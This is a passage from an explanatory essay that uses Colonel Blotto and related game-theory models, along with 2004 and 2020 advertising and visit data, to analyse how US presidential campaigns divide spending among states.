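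| Democratic head start | Democrats' average spending | Republicans' average spending | Combined | Democrats' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $27.5 million | $27.5 million | $55 million | 50% |
| $20 million | $11.1 million | $23.9 million | $35 million | 57% |
| $40 million | $2.0 million | $13.0 million | $15 million | 76% |
| $55 million or more | $0 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

When a dollar is worth the same to both parties, their combined spending in a state equals the state's worth in dollars minus the head start, or zero if the head start is larger. The chance of winning is now a result of the game, not an assumption.

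Both parties also spend nothing in a state where the head start is larger than the trailing party's whole budget, however valuable the state is. Vu and Loiseau drop such states and solve the game for the rest.

They also allow one party's dollars to be more effective than the other's in some states, but this alone wouldn't keep both parties from spending there. If Democratic ads in California were ten times as effective as Republican ads, but the Democrats had no lead to begin with, the Republicans could win the state with a tiny purchase whenever the Democrats spent nothing, so the Democrats would have to spend something.

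In a national campaign, the value of spending a dollar elsewhere depends on the head starts in every state. Vu and Loiseau prove that consistent values for the two parties' dollars always exist, and give a fast method for approximating them. The spending plans based on these values are an equilibrium of the Lotto game. Scaling the plans to fit fixed budgets gives an approximate equilibrium, as it also does in the game with differing valuations.

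### The states without ads

Head starts and differing valuations predict similar total spending in a state, so it is hard to tell them apart from spending totals. If the favorite has a 75% chance of winning, Vié's formula predicts that the state receives 33% of what it would as a toss-up, and the head-start model predicts 29%. If the favorite has a 95% chance, both predict about 5%.

The theories differ on whether spending ever reaches zero. If the parties value states differently, both spend something on average in every state that both value above zero. But if one party has a large enough head start in a state, neither party spends anything there. In the last weeks of the 2004 campaign, 23 states had no ads.

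Differing valuations could bring predicted spending close to zero only if the numbers were extreme. If the sixteen states that received more than $1 million were toss-ups, the Republicans' chance of winning California would have to be less than about one in 80,000 for Vié's formula to put average spending there below about $950, the price of one ad.

But some of the 23 zeros are weak evidence. FairVote's data could have missed ads in the small markets of states such as Wyoming and Montana, and New Jersey's viewers saw ads on Philadelphia stations. The zeros in California and Illinois are more reliable because each state has large markets of its own.

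Differing valuations could also explain why a party spends nothing in a state if a useful advertising campaign has a minimum cost. If that minimum is $1 million in California, a party that should spend $50,000 there on average will usually spend nothing. Or the Republicans may have valued California at exactly zero because they saw no chance of winning it. The cases of zero spending therefore favor head starts but don't rule out differing valuations.

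The head starts would have to be large. If Florida was a toss-up, the spending there implies that an electoral vote was worth about $2.4 million. A lead of about $7 million would then be enough to keep both parties out of a three-vote state. California would be worth $131 million, more than the Republican side's whole budget of $105 million, so a lead of $105 million would be enough there. The 2000 result is consistent with a lead of that size but is far from enough to establish it.

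Small amounts of spending are hard to explain with the head-start model. In the model, a trailing party should spend either nothing or more than the leader's head start, because anything in between is wasted. Yet the Democratic side spent $38,852 in South Carolina, $89,141 in Alabama and $285,985 in Oklahoma. All the Alabama money came from the state's Democratic Party, which may not have been trying to win the state's electoral votes.

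Some of the $336,554 that Democratic groups spent in Tennessee was probably meant for Arkansas. In the week of 24 October the liberal group MoveOn.org spent $160,749 in Tennessee and $159,384 in Arkansas, and Memphis stations reach viewers in both states. But this can't explain Bush's own spending in Washington state, where he was behind. He spent around $50,000 a week there at first and stopped after four weeks. He may have been unsure how far behind he was.

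Head starts fit the campaigns' choice of states fairly well. The twelve states with the closest results received 96% of the money. (FairVote's list of the twelve omits Minnesota, but its 96% figure is correct only with Minnesota included.) But head starts don't explain how the campaigns divided the money among those twelve, since Florida, the least close of them, received the most per electoral vote.

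The final margin also doesn't fully explain which states the campaigns contested. Bush won West Virginia by about 13 percentage points and Kerry won California by about 10, but West Virginia received $443,000 per electoral vote and California received nothing. The campaigns may have expected a closer result in West Virginia. Kerry spent $230,383 there in the week of 26 September, but $51,349 in the week of 24 October.

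### Which side should spend more

Which party spends more in a state is a better test, because the two theories make opposite predictions about it. If the parties value the state differently, the favorite spends more because it values the state more. If the favorite instead has a head start, the underdog spends more on average, because it has to make up the lead before its money has any effect.

The next table adds the head-start predictions, calculated from the same spending totals, to the earlier comparison of seven contested states. Each figure is again the favorite's spending divided by the underdog's.

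| State | Predicted by head starts | Predicted by differing valuations | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Colorado | 0.20 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Maine | 0.13 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| West Virginia | 0.10 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Oregon | 0.07 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Missouri | 0.05 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Washington | 0.02 | 22 | 5.5 |

The actual ratio falls between the two predictions in every state, and in all but Washington it is fairly close to 1. At least in their simple forms, both theories are wrong about the split.

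The all-or-nothing winning rule is probably the cause. Suppose the Democrats have a 70% chance of winning Michigan, and $1 million raises either party's chance by one percentage point. With 17 electoral votes at stake, the money gains either party 0.17 votes on average, so both have the same reason to spend there even though the Democrats are ahead. If the Democrats' lead is so large that $1 million barely changes the odds, neither party has much reason to spend. Head starts combined with uncertain results can therefore explain both the neglect of safe states and the similarity between the parties' spending.

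*Targeted Campaign Competition, Loyal Voters, and Supermajorities* (Boyer, Konrad and Roberson, 2017) also finds that candidates spend the same amount on average even when one has an advantage. In its model, candidates target individual voters and decide how much to spend in total. Most voters support whichever candidate makes more effort to persuade them, but some are loyal to one candidate whatever happens. The candidate with loyal voters is more likely to win.

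Loyal voters discourage the disadvantaged candidate, and the effect on spending is stronger when candidates need a majority than when they want as many votes as possible. Average spending is the same whether or not the candidates know which voters are loyal. If each state were a separate election of this kind, both sides would spend similar amounts, and less in lopsided states, much as they did in 2004. But the model has only one election, so it can't predict how a campaign would divide a fixed budget among several states.

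### Leanings under the Electoral College and a popular vote

Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, combine state leanings with uncertain results. Two candidates divide equal amounts of campaign time among ten fictional states. If they spend $x$ and $y$ in a state where their existing support is $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the first candidate's expected share of the votes cast is

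$$\frac{x+\alpha}{x+\alpha+y+\beta}.$$

Existing support is measured in campaign time. In the largest state, one candidate starts with support equal to 45% of a whole campaign and the other with 71%. If neither campaigns there, the weaker candidate expects 39% of the vote. If the weaker candidate spends a tenth of the campaign there and the other spends none, this rises to 44%. If both candidates' existing support is ten times as large, the same effort adds only half a percentage point.

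Head starts are why the model can predict zero spending in some states. Under Brams and Davis's winning rule, a party that spends a single dollar in a state its rival ignores wins every undecided voter there, so at least one party always has a reason to spend. When one party already has more support in a state, a single dollar is no longer enough for its rival to win there.

Morales and Thraves raised existing support in all ten states together and compared two voting systems. In both, candidates maximize their chance of winning the election. When existing support is small, they campaign in eight of the ten states under either system. At the original level of support, they concentrate on the three largest states.

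When existing support is five or more times the original level, the two systems produce very different campaigns. Under a national popular vote, each candidate spends all the available time in a single large state where the other candidate is ahead, because that state has the most opposing voters to win over. Under the Electoral College, winning over some of those voters is useless if the candidate still loses the state, so both candidates abandon the two largest states and move to smaller, more evenly divided ones.

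At fifty times the original level, both candidates spend all their time in the fourth-largest state. The gap in existing support there is twice a candidate's entire campaign time, so the trailing candidate can't close it, contrary to Morales and Thraves's explanation that the gap is small enough for a campaign to overcome. The state is still worth contesting because its result is partly random. If the candidate with more support were certain to win the state, neither candidate would spend any time there.

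If real leanings are strong, these results suggest that a popular vote would lead Republicans to campaign in California and Democrats to campaign in Texas. Morales and Thraves report that under the existing system, California and Texas had one campaign event each in 2016, while Florida had 71.

The uncertainty of state results also affects whether candidates need to be unpredictable. When results were highly uncertain, the computed solution gave each candidate a single fixed plan. When results were more predictable, each candidate had to choose at random among several plans, with an average of 13 at the most predictable setting. A real campaign in an uncertain election may therefore have little need to randomize.

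But the model doesn't always have the candidates spend alike. At the original level of support, the candidate who was behind in the largest state spent about 72% of the campaign there on average, while the other spent about 37%. The parties' 2004 plans were much more similar. Morales and Thraves did not estimate leanings for real states, so their results show how sufficiently strong leanings could produce the 2004 pattern, but not whether the actual leanings were that strong.

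### Spending that changes the head starts

So far the head starts have been fixed, but a party can also spend money to change them. This is the argument for a "50-state strategy", in which a party organizes even in states it expects to lose. If organizing reduces its rival's lead in later elections, the party may have a reason to spend in a state it can't win this year.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, discuss a related type of spending called "infrastructure investment". It adds the same amount of force to every battlefield for less than the cost of buying that amount separately on each. A player uses it to provide the smallest amount it wants on any battlefield, then adds targeted spending where it wants more.

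If a national advertising campaign costs $10 million and has roughly the same effect as spending $1 million in each of the 51 contests, it is worth buying for the contested states alone. California's voters see the ads too, although neither party is trying to win them over. The effects cancel out if both parties buy the same amount, but if only one party buys national ads, it gains a small head start everywhere. In 2004 this could have mattered only slightly on television, because cable spending was less than a twentieth of local television spending.

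The zeros in FairVote's data suggest that neither party thought television ads in the last weeks were a good long-term investment in safe states. The parties may still have invested in those states through staff, offices and volunteers, which the data exclude.

### What each campaign knows about the other

Washburn's *Blotto Politics* combines head starts with majority rule. The parties know each other's budgets, but what they know about each other's spending varies across three cases. In the first, one party knows the other's plan. In the second, both parties spend continuously, and each gradually learns what the other has spent. In the third, neither knows anything about the other's spending, as in an ordinary Blotto game.

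The example with states of 5, 4 and 3 electoral votes shows how much a head start can matter. Any two states provide a majority, and each party has $12 million to spend. Suppose the Democrats have a head start of $1 million in every state.

- **The Democrats' plan is known.** They lose. Even if they spend $4 million in each state, the Republicans can win two states by spending slightly more than $5 million in each. Any other division makes some pair of states cheaper to win.
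- **Spending is hidden.** The Democrats can win at least half the time by using the mixed strategy for three equal prizes. That strategy wins half the time when the parties start level, and a head start can only help.
- **Spending is gradually revealed.** Money already spent works like an additional head start, because the rival can see it and the party can't move it. If the Democrats spend $8 million in one state early on, they have $4 million left. Republicans who have saved their whole budget can then spend $6 million in each of the other two states and win both, whatever the Democrats do.

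With a head start of $3 million in every state, the Democrats no longer need to keep their spending plans secret. They can announce that they will spend $4 million in each state, and the Republicans would need more than $14 million to win two of them.

Head starts can also make it irrelevant whether the parties know each other's plans. Suppose the Democrats lead by more than $12 million in the 5-vote state and the Republicans lead by more than $12 million in the 4-vote state. Neither party can overcome the other's lead, so only the 3-vote state is in doubt, and both parties spend their whole budgets there. They would do the same if they simply wanted as many electoral votes as possible, because no other votes are in doubt.

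## Aiming for a majority and the states likely to decide it

Neither party gains from spending in a state where one of them has a large enough head start, however many electoral votes the state has. Spending can also be pointless in a state that could go either way. Candidates need 270 electoral votes, so winning a state helps them only if its result decides the election.

### Close and pivotal

Suppose again that three states have 5, 4 and 3 electoral votes, so any two make a majority. The Democrats are certain to win the 5-vote state, and the other two are toss-ups. Another $1 million would raise the Democrats' chance in either toss-up from 50% to 55%, but would change nothing in the 5-vote state.

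The Democrats need only one of the two toss-ups, so they start with a 75% chance of winning the election. Spending the extra $1 million in either toss-up raises this to 77.5%. A party that only wants to win therefore has no reason to prefer the 4-vote state to the 3-vote state, and it gains nothing by spending more in the 5-vote state. A party that wants as many electoral votes as possible would also ignore the 5-vote state, but it would prefer the 4-vote state, where the money adds 0.2 votes on average, compared with 0.15 in the 3-vote state.

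If the Democrats are certain of the 4-vote state too, they have already won the election. The 3-vote state is still a toss-up, so parties that want as many electoral votes as possible would spend all their money there, while parties that only want to win would have no reason to spend anything.

A candidate who wants a majority should therefore look for states that are close and *pivotal* at the same time. A state is pivotal if its result decides who reaches 270 electoral votes. California, for example, would have been close in 2004 if Bush had gained ten points on Kerry everywhere, but Bush would then have won easily without it.

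The same reasoning applies to a single vote. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) multiply the chance that a candidate needs the voter's state by the chance that the state is tied if so. A week before the 2008 election, a vote was most likely to decide the presidency in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was about one in 10 million.

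### Snyder's comparison of the two aims

Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, modeled two parties competing for seats in a legislature. He found that parties trying to win as many seats as possible on average can behave in qualitatively different ways from parties trying to maximize their chance of a majority. Unequal seats can't be the reason, because every seat in his model has the same value, as Duffy and Matros (2017) point out in *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games*. Snyder's parties also have no fixed budgets, but decide how much to spend and bear the cost.

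Strömberg (2001), in *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation*, cites Snyder's result that parties spend more in the leading party's safe districts than in the trailing party's.

An example with five districts shows why aiming for a majority can have this effect. The leading party has a 90% chance in two districts, an even chance in two and a 10% chance in one. A district is pivotal when the other four split two to two. This happens 45.5% of the time for each 90% district but only 29.5% of the time for the 10% district, because the other four districts are balanced overall in the first case and favor the leading party in the second. If money changes the odds equally in both kinds of district, a party trying to win as many seats as possible should spend the same in each, but a party trying to win a majority should spend more in the 90% districts.

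### National and state swings

In Strömberg's model, two candidates aim to win a majority in the Electoral College. They divide a fixed number of campaign days among the states. Campaigning in a state makes a candidate more attractive to its voters, who differ in how much they lean toward either party.

The candidates don't know how popular they will be on election day. Strömberg divides this uncertainty into a national swing, which moves every state in the same direction, and a separate swing in each state. Both follow a bell curve. National swings don't change the order of the states from most Democratic to most Republican, so if there were no state swings, only the state in the middle of that order could be pivotal, and it would be the only one worth visiting.

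Once the national swing is fixed, the states' results are independent of each other. Strömberg can then treat the total number of electoral votes as approximately following a bell curve, and average over all possible national swings. Ignoring a small correction, the value of campaigning in state $s$ is

$$Q_s \approx v_s \int T(\eta)\, C_s(\eta)\, h(\eta)\, d\eta.$$

Here $v_s$ is the state's number of electoral votes and $\eta$ is the national swing. The likelihood of a swing of this size is $h(\eta)$. Given that swing, $C_s(\eta)$ is the likelihood that the state is tied, and $T(\eta)$ is the likelihood that the electoral vote is evenly divided. A state scores high only if the same national swing makes both the state and the Electoral College close.

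In equilibrium both candidates choose the same plan. If every doubling of a candidate's days in a state has the same effect on its voters, the state's share of each candidate's campaign days equals its share of the sum of the $Q_s$.

Strömberg checked the formula by simulating each election from 1988 to 2000 a million times. He counted how often each state was pivotal and had a result between 49% and 51%. Per electoral vote, these counts had a correlation of 0.994 with the formula's values.

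Between equally close states, $Q_s$ is roughly proportional to electoral votes, without the extra half power of the 3/2's rule.

A state's value per electoral vote follows a bell curve when plotted against its expected result, but the peak isn't always at 50–50. If Republicans lead 60–40 nationally, the election will be close only if something moves the whole country ten points toward the Democrats. States that now look 60–40 Republican would then be close, and states that now look even would be safely Democratic. Swings in individual states pull the peak back toward 50–50. With Strömberg's typical estimates, the best states to visit are those where Republicans lead about 55–45.

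The small correction comes from the candidates' attitudes to risk. The trailing candidate wants the electoral vote to be less predictable, and the leading candidate wants it to be more predictable. This gives both a reason to spend extra time in large states where the overall leader is ahead, as in Snyder's result. In September 2000, when Gore was the overall leader, it was a reason to spend more time in Michigan, where he led, and less in North Carolina, where Bush led.

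### How polls feed the model

To use the formula, Strömberg needed an expected result for every state and a measure of how wrong it might be. He estimated both from 672 state results in the 14 presidential elections from 1948 to 2000. His forecasts use national polls from early September, economic growth, whether the president is running again, each state's previous results and, since 1988, polls in each state.

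The forecasts miss a state's vote by three percentage points on average and pick the wrong winner in 14% of states. For the years with state polls, the typical state swing is about 3.1 points and the typical national swing about 1.3 points. The value of an electoral vote therefore falls fairly slowly as a state becomes less competitive. An electoral vote in a state expected to split 55–45 in an even national election is worth about 30% as much as one in a toss-up state.

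In mid-September 2000, the states most likely to be both pivotal and close were Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio, each in 2.2% to 3.4% of simulations. Because California was among them, Bush's television spending there that year looks less wasteful than the final result suggests.

### The fit to campaign visits

Strömberg compared the model with candidates' visits to each state, counting a visit by a vice-presidential candidate as half a visit. The model fit the 2000 campaign well. Eight of its top ten states were also among the ten that received the most visits, although Iowa, Illinois and Maine received more visits than predicted and Colorado received fewer. For the three earlier elections, he had data only on the presidential candidates' visits.

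| Election | Expected Democratic share in September | Correlation of visits with the model | Correlation per electoral vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 46% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1992 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1996 | 56% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 51% | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The last column is the harder test, since any model that predicts candidates will go to large states will do fairly well in the column before it. The model did badly by this measure in 1988 and 1996, when one candidate was well ahead. Strömberg suggests that in uneven races candidates may have aims other than winning, and it is harder to work out which states matter.

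These failures matter because the model differs most from a simple rule of visiting large, close states when the national race is uneven. In 1996, under the model, both candidates would have gone to states where Bill Clinton led by about 53–47, not to the closest states. When the national race is even, as in 2000, the close states are also the ones likely to be pivotal, so a candidate who followed the simple rule would fit the model well.

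*How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008), which contains the published version of the model, reports a correlation of 0.9 between predicted and actual visits in both 2000 and 2004. Outside the Beltway's *Against the Electoral College III* gives some visit counts from a manuscript of that paper. Florida received 25.5 visits in 2000 and 52 in 2004, while Ohio received 15 and 41. Twenty states received none in 2004.

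### What the model implies for advertising in 2004

A rough calculation extends the comparison to the 2004 advertising figures by applying Strömberg's bell curve to all 51 contests, using each state's actual result as the campaigns' forecast. The model therefore uses information the campaigns didn't have, but the calculation doesn't use spending to identify the battleground states.

The table compares actual spending with three versions of the calculation. The first uses the uncertainty Strömberg estimated for early September. The second halves that uncertainty, since campaigns know more in the last weeks. The third keeps the September uncertainty but assumes that the returns to campaigning in a state fall more slowly.

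| State | Actual | September uncertainty | Half the uncertainty | Slowly falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27% | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Ohio | 20% | 11% | 21% | 23% |
| Pennsylvania | 16% | 9% | 11% | 17% |
| Michigan | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Wisconsin | 6% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Iowa | 4% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| California | 0% | 7% | 0% | 6% |
| Money that would have to move | | 34% | 20% | 21% |

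Even the first version is much better than the proportional rule, under which 70% of the money would have to move. The first version would give Texas and New York together about 0.2% of the money. But it would give California more than Wisconsin, because California has so many electoral votes and a September forecast could easily be wrong by several points.

Halving the uncertainty resolves the mismatch in California. Most of the remaining mismatch is in Florida, which would receive little more than half of its actual share. Part of the reason is hindsight, since Bush won Florida by five points but the campaigns probably expected a closer result.

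The third version comes closer for Florida. Strömberg estimated the effect of visits by comparing states where Bush and Gore spent different amounts of time. Gore gained 0.4 percentage points where he spent one day and Bush spent none, and 0.3 points where he spent ten days and Bush spent seven, as in Florida. These estimates imply that the total effect of a candidate's visits grows with the number of days raised to the power 0.65. A campaign should then spend in proportion to $Q_s$ raised to a power of nearly 3.

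The faster the returns on spending in a state fall, the sooner a campaign does better by moving to the next one. If returns fall slowly, it does better by staying in the best states, so small differences in value between states lead to large differences in spending. This would explain why Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania received so much more spending per electoral vote than smaller states that were just as close.

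But the estimate of 0.65 has a standard error of 0.5, so returns could fall quickly or hardly at all. It is also based on visits, not advertising. Combining slowly falling returns with half the uncertainty would give Ohio more than half of the money, so the two changes can't simply be added together.

Unlike explanations based on differing valuations or simple head starts, the model predicts that both parties will divide their budgets in the same way, as Bush and Kerry very nearly did with their own ads.

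None of this shows that the campaigns were aiming for a majority rather than for as many electoral votes as possible. If they had wanted as many as possible, less than a tenth of the money would go to a different state in the first version of the calculation. The national race in 2004 was close enough that both aims led to nearly the same allocation.

### Whether this is still a Blotto game

In Strömberg's model, a candidate can outspend the other in a state and still lose it, so the model is not strictly a Colonel Blotto game. Duffy and Matros call a game "stochastic Blotto" if two players divide fixed budgets and chance helps decide who wins each battlefield.

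If chance affects who wins a state, so that spending a dollar more than the other party only slightly improves the odds, knowing the other party's plan is much less useful. The parties then may not need to randomize their spending, and a fixed plan can be an equilibrium.

Duffy and Matros describe two results for a winning rule in which a party's chance of winning a state equals its share of the spending there. Friedman showed in 1958 that parties should follow the proportional rule if they want to maximize their average number of electoral votes. Lake showed in 1978 that if parties have equal budgets and want a majority, they should divide their spending according to the *Banzhaf index*. A state's index is the number of combinations of states that make a majority and would lose it without that state, divided by the sum of these counts for all the states.

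With states of 5, 4 and 3 electoral votes, the index is one-third for each state. If each party has $12 million, it therefore spends $4 million in every state. This matches the average in Borel's game, but here the parties don't need to hide their allocations.

Lake's rule treats every state as winnable and depends only on how electoral votes combine. For the 51 contests of 2004, the index gives California about 11% and Florida 5%, close to their shares of the electoral vote. The need for a majority therefore can't explain the 2004 advertising pattern without party leanings.

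Uncertainty does not always make a fixed plan possible. Strömberg's equilibrium requires suitably diminishing returns to campaigning. In Morales and Thraves's model, candidates could stick to a single plan only when results were very uncertain. Presidential campaigns are probably closer to that case, because an extra day in a state gains a fraction of a point, while the state's result can easily differ from the September forecast by three points.

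Exact solutions may also be impractical to compute when campaigns allocate several kinds of resources, such as staff, money and political support, each of which may be more useful in some states than in others. Since 2016, computer scientists have had a method for solving the ordinary Blotto game, in which all units are interchangeable, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the game. In *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College*, Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues (2021) give evidence that no such method exists for finding optimal strategies when resources differ in kind.

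They also give an efficient method for finding strategies that are close to optimal, with a guarantee of how close. The hardness result describes how the computation needed grows as games get larger, so it doesn't prove that a game with 51 contests is unsolvable. Their players also try to win as many battlefields as possible, not a majority. Still, a campaign manager with several kinds of resources has good reason to settle for an approximate plan.

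### Majority rule in the laboratory

Duffy and Matros tested whether people change their spending when their aim changes. In their experiment, 144 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates played in pairs and divided 120 tokens among four prizes. A player's chance of winning a prize equaled their share of the tokens bid on it.

Each student played 20 rounds under a total rule, which paid for the value of every prize won, and 20 under a majority rule, which paid only the player with more than half of the total value. Half of the sessions started with the total rule and the other half with the majority rule. The students didn't know in advance that the rule would change, and they played against randomly chosen opponents from a group of six.

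In half of the sessions, the prizes were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points. Any two of the three larger prizes make a majority, so the 10-point prize can never decide the game. In the other sessions, the prizes were worth 45, 25, 20 and 10 points. A player could then win a majority with the 45-point prize and any other prize, or with all three smaller prizes, so the 10-point prize was as useful as the 25-point one.

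| Prize values | Rule | Equilibrium bids | Average bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Total | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Total | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The result is clearest for the 10-point prize. Under the majority rule, students bid more than four times as much on it when it could be pivotal as when it couldn't, even though it was worth the same number of points in both cases.

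Individual bids varied widely around the averages. Only 43% of bids on the useless prize were zero, and in most cases fewer than a quarter of bids matched the equilibrium exactly. Bids were further from equilibrium under the majority rule, perhaps because working out which prizes are pivotal is harder than bidding in proportion to their values. In the first majority game, students bid too much on the 30-point prize and too little on the 35-point one. Duffy and Matros suggest that the students may have expected their opponents to favor the largest prize or the smallest useful one.

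The students also tended to bid more on the large prizes when the list ran from the smallest to the largest, as if they were saving tokens for the end. Despite these departures, the equilibrium plan was the best reply to the average bids in all four games.

In *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues studied majority games with one large battlefield and several equal small ones. A player wins by taking the large battlefield and any small one, or by taking all the small ones. Duffy and Matros's second set of prizes has the same structure, but here the solution is a mixed strategy. In theory, the large battlefield should receive more than its proportional share of resources, and players should usually spread their resources widely instead of concentrating on just enough battlefields to win.

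In the experiment, players favored the large battlefield, but by less than the theory predicts. They spread their resources more often as they gained experience, though still not often enough. Less predictable players did better than those who repeated similar plans.

The experiments show that people can learn to value battlefields by how likely each is to decide the outcome. But the players had many rounds of practice, and no battlefield leaned toward either side. Campaign managers in 2004 had to judge which states were pivotal and which were winnable.

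### Florida and Pennsylvania after 2004

Later elections offer another test, because states' leanings can change while their electoral votes stay nearly the same. In October 2004, Kerry and his party were running no ads in Virginia or North Carolina. FairVote's *2008's Shrinking Battleground and Its Stark Impact on Campaign Activity* counts 23 campaign events in Virginia and 15 in North Carolina between 5 September and election day in 2008, out of 300 nationally. Florida's share of campaign visits fell from 21% in 2004 to 15% in 2008. Each state had the same number of electoral votes in both elections, so no rule based only on electoral votes could predict these changes.

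Strömberg's 2024 primer on the Electoral College reports that California and New York received the largest shares of candidate visits in 1976, 12% and 10%, but none in 2020. The model also explains the distribution of visits in 1976 well. The primer attributes the increased concentration since then to states moving further toward one party or the other and to better polls, which have made it easier to tell early which states are safe. In the formula, the first change moves states away from the peak of the bell curve, and the second makes the curve narrower. The extra electoral votes that small states receive for their senators have almost no effect on how unequal the visits are.

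Outside the Beltway's *Presidential Campaign Down to Six States* reproduces television advertising figures that National Public Radio compiled in September 2020 from data by the tracking firm Advertising Analytics. They cover about $716 million in 14 states, including ads that the campaigns and their allies had booked but not yet run. The next table compares each state's share with its share in the last weeks of 2004.

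| State | Electoral votes, 2004 | Share of spending, 2004 | Electoral votes, 2020 | Share of spending, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27 | 27% | 29 | 23% |
| Pennsylvania | 21 | 16% | 20 | 17% |
| North Carolina | 15 | under 1% | 15 | 12% |
| Michigan | 17 | 6% | 16 | 11% |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 6% | 10 | 11% |
| Arizona | 10 | under 1% | 11 | 10% |
| Ohio | 20 | 20% | 18 | 4% |

The periods differ, so small changes mean little. But Ohio lost most of its share of the money even though it lost only two electoral votes. North Carolina's share rose from almost nothing to 12% with no change in its electoral votes. Florida still had the largest share of the money, more than four times its share of electoral votes.

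The two parties' spending was less alike than in 2004. One side would have had to move about 21% of its money between states to match the other, compared with 8% in 2004. Joe Biden and his allies put 15% of their money into Michigan, while Donald Trump's side put 6% there. Trump's side put 13% into Ohio, Georgia and Iowa combined, while Biden's put in 3%. These differences fit poorly with a model in which both parties should choose the same plan, although the parties still had six weeks to adjust their spending.

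By 2024 Florida had 30 electoral votes, three more than in 2004, and Pennsylvania had 19, two fewer. Allocating spending by electoral votes would have increased Florida's share and reduced Pennsylvania's. But Trump had won Florida twice, by a larger margin the second time, and in October 2024 the newsletter Silver Bulletin no longer counted it among the seven swing states. In Strömberg's updated model, Pennsylvania was the state most likely to be both close and decisive.

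## Advertising prices and the campaigns' reactions to each other

In the basic Blotto game, a dollar is equally useful in every state, and neither party sees where the other is spending. Television advertising fits neither assumption, because ad prices vary by location and campaigns track each other's purchases during the race.

### What a dollar bought in 2004

Dividing FairVote's spending totals by its ad counts gives the average price of an ad in each state. The table compares four contested states by price and by three measures of how much advertising they received.

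| State | Average price of an ad | Dollars per electoral vote | Ads per electoral vote | Dollars per vote cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $1,159 | $2,381,000 | 2,055 | $8.45 |
| Ohio | $1,071 | $2,363,000 | 2,207 | $8.40 |
| Pennsylvania | $1,218 | $1,753,000 | 1,439 | $6.38 |
| New Hampshire | $777 | $1,152,000 | 1,482 | $6.80 |

Per electoral vote, Florida received the most money, but Ohio received the most ads. Pennsylvania received about 50% more money per electoral vote than New Hampshire but slightly fewer ads. Minnesota ranks above Michigan in money but below it in ads, because an ad in Minnesota cost $1,757 on average, compared with $952 nationally. If every ad had cost the national average, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania together would have received 52% of the money instead of 62%, so most of the concentration would have remained.

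Counting ads overcorrects for price, however. An ad in Miami costs more than one in Des Moines mainly because more people see it. The price of reaching a thousand viewers varies much less. In the data from Gordon and Hartmann (2016), *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, that price averaged about $7.80 in 2004, with a standard deviation of about $2.20 across markets. A market one standard deviation above the average was therefore 28% more expensive. That difference is small compared with the one in Florida, where spending per electoral vote was more than five times what the proportional rule would have given the state.

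The price also depends on the buyer. In the 60 days before a general election, stations must offer candidates their lowest rate for a given type of slot, while parties and outside groups pay the market price. FairVote's figures probably don't reflect this difference, because CMAG estimated costs from the average price of each time slot. In the Brennan Center's *Candidates Come To Strategic Fork In California* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Goldstein said that parties and groups were paying significant premiums, so the published figures for them were too low.

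Campaigns can also push prices up by buying so much time. Some of the gap between prices in Florida and in uncontested states may therefore come from the concentrated spending.

### Markets that cross state borders

Campaigns buy airtime by television market, and a market can include voters they don't need. Ads on Philadelphia stations, for example, also reach parts of New Jersey. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes a school district there that is split between the Philadelphia and New York markets. In 2008, voters on the Philadelphia side could see a large volume of presidential advertising, while their neighbors on the New York side could not.

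Campaigns reach many New Hampshire voters through Boston stations, whose viewers mostly live in safely Democratic Massachusetts. If one in five of a station's viewers lives in the contested state, reaching a thousand viewers there costs five times the station's usual price per thousand.

Researchers also have to decide which state to count such ads under. The map of 2000 spending in the Brennan Center's *Presidential Profile* shows money in Massachusetts, which Gore won by 27 points, and none in New Hampshire, which was close. FairVote's 2004 figures show $4.6 million in New Hampshire and nothing in Massachusetts. The 2000 map almost certainly counts ads on Boston stations under Massachusetts, even though the campaigns meant them for New Hampshire. Comparing small states across datasets is therefore risky.

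### A model with prices and flexible budgets

Gordon and Hartmann included advertising prices in a model of the 2000 and 2004 campaigns. They used data on advertising in 75 markets, which had 78% of the national population, and on votes in the 1,607 counties in those markets. They counted all ads for a candidate after 1 September, whoever paid for them, and estimated how many times an average voter saw them.

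Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, so a simple comparison of ads and votes would be misleading. Gordon and Hartmann looked at changes in advertising that came from changes in price. If cars or soap sell better in a city and commercial advertisers bid up the price of airtime, candidates will buy less of it there, for reasons unrelated to voters' opinions. Gordon and Hartmann used each market's prices from the year before the election, when no major political campaigns were affecting them.

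In the model, advertising has diminishing returns. If voters in a market see a candidate's ads $A$ times on average, the ads raise the candidate's appeal by $\alpha \log(1+A)$, where $\alpha$ measures how well ads work. Each candidate buys more until the next exposure is worth no more than its price $\omega$:

$$R \times P \times \frac{\alpha}{1+A} = \omega.$$

Here $P$ is how much a small gain in appeal in this market would raise the candidate's chance of winning the election. As in Strömberg's formula, $P$ is large only if the market could tip its state and the state could tip the election. $R$, which Gordon and Hartmann call the candidate's "financial strength", converts the chance of winning into dollars.

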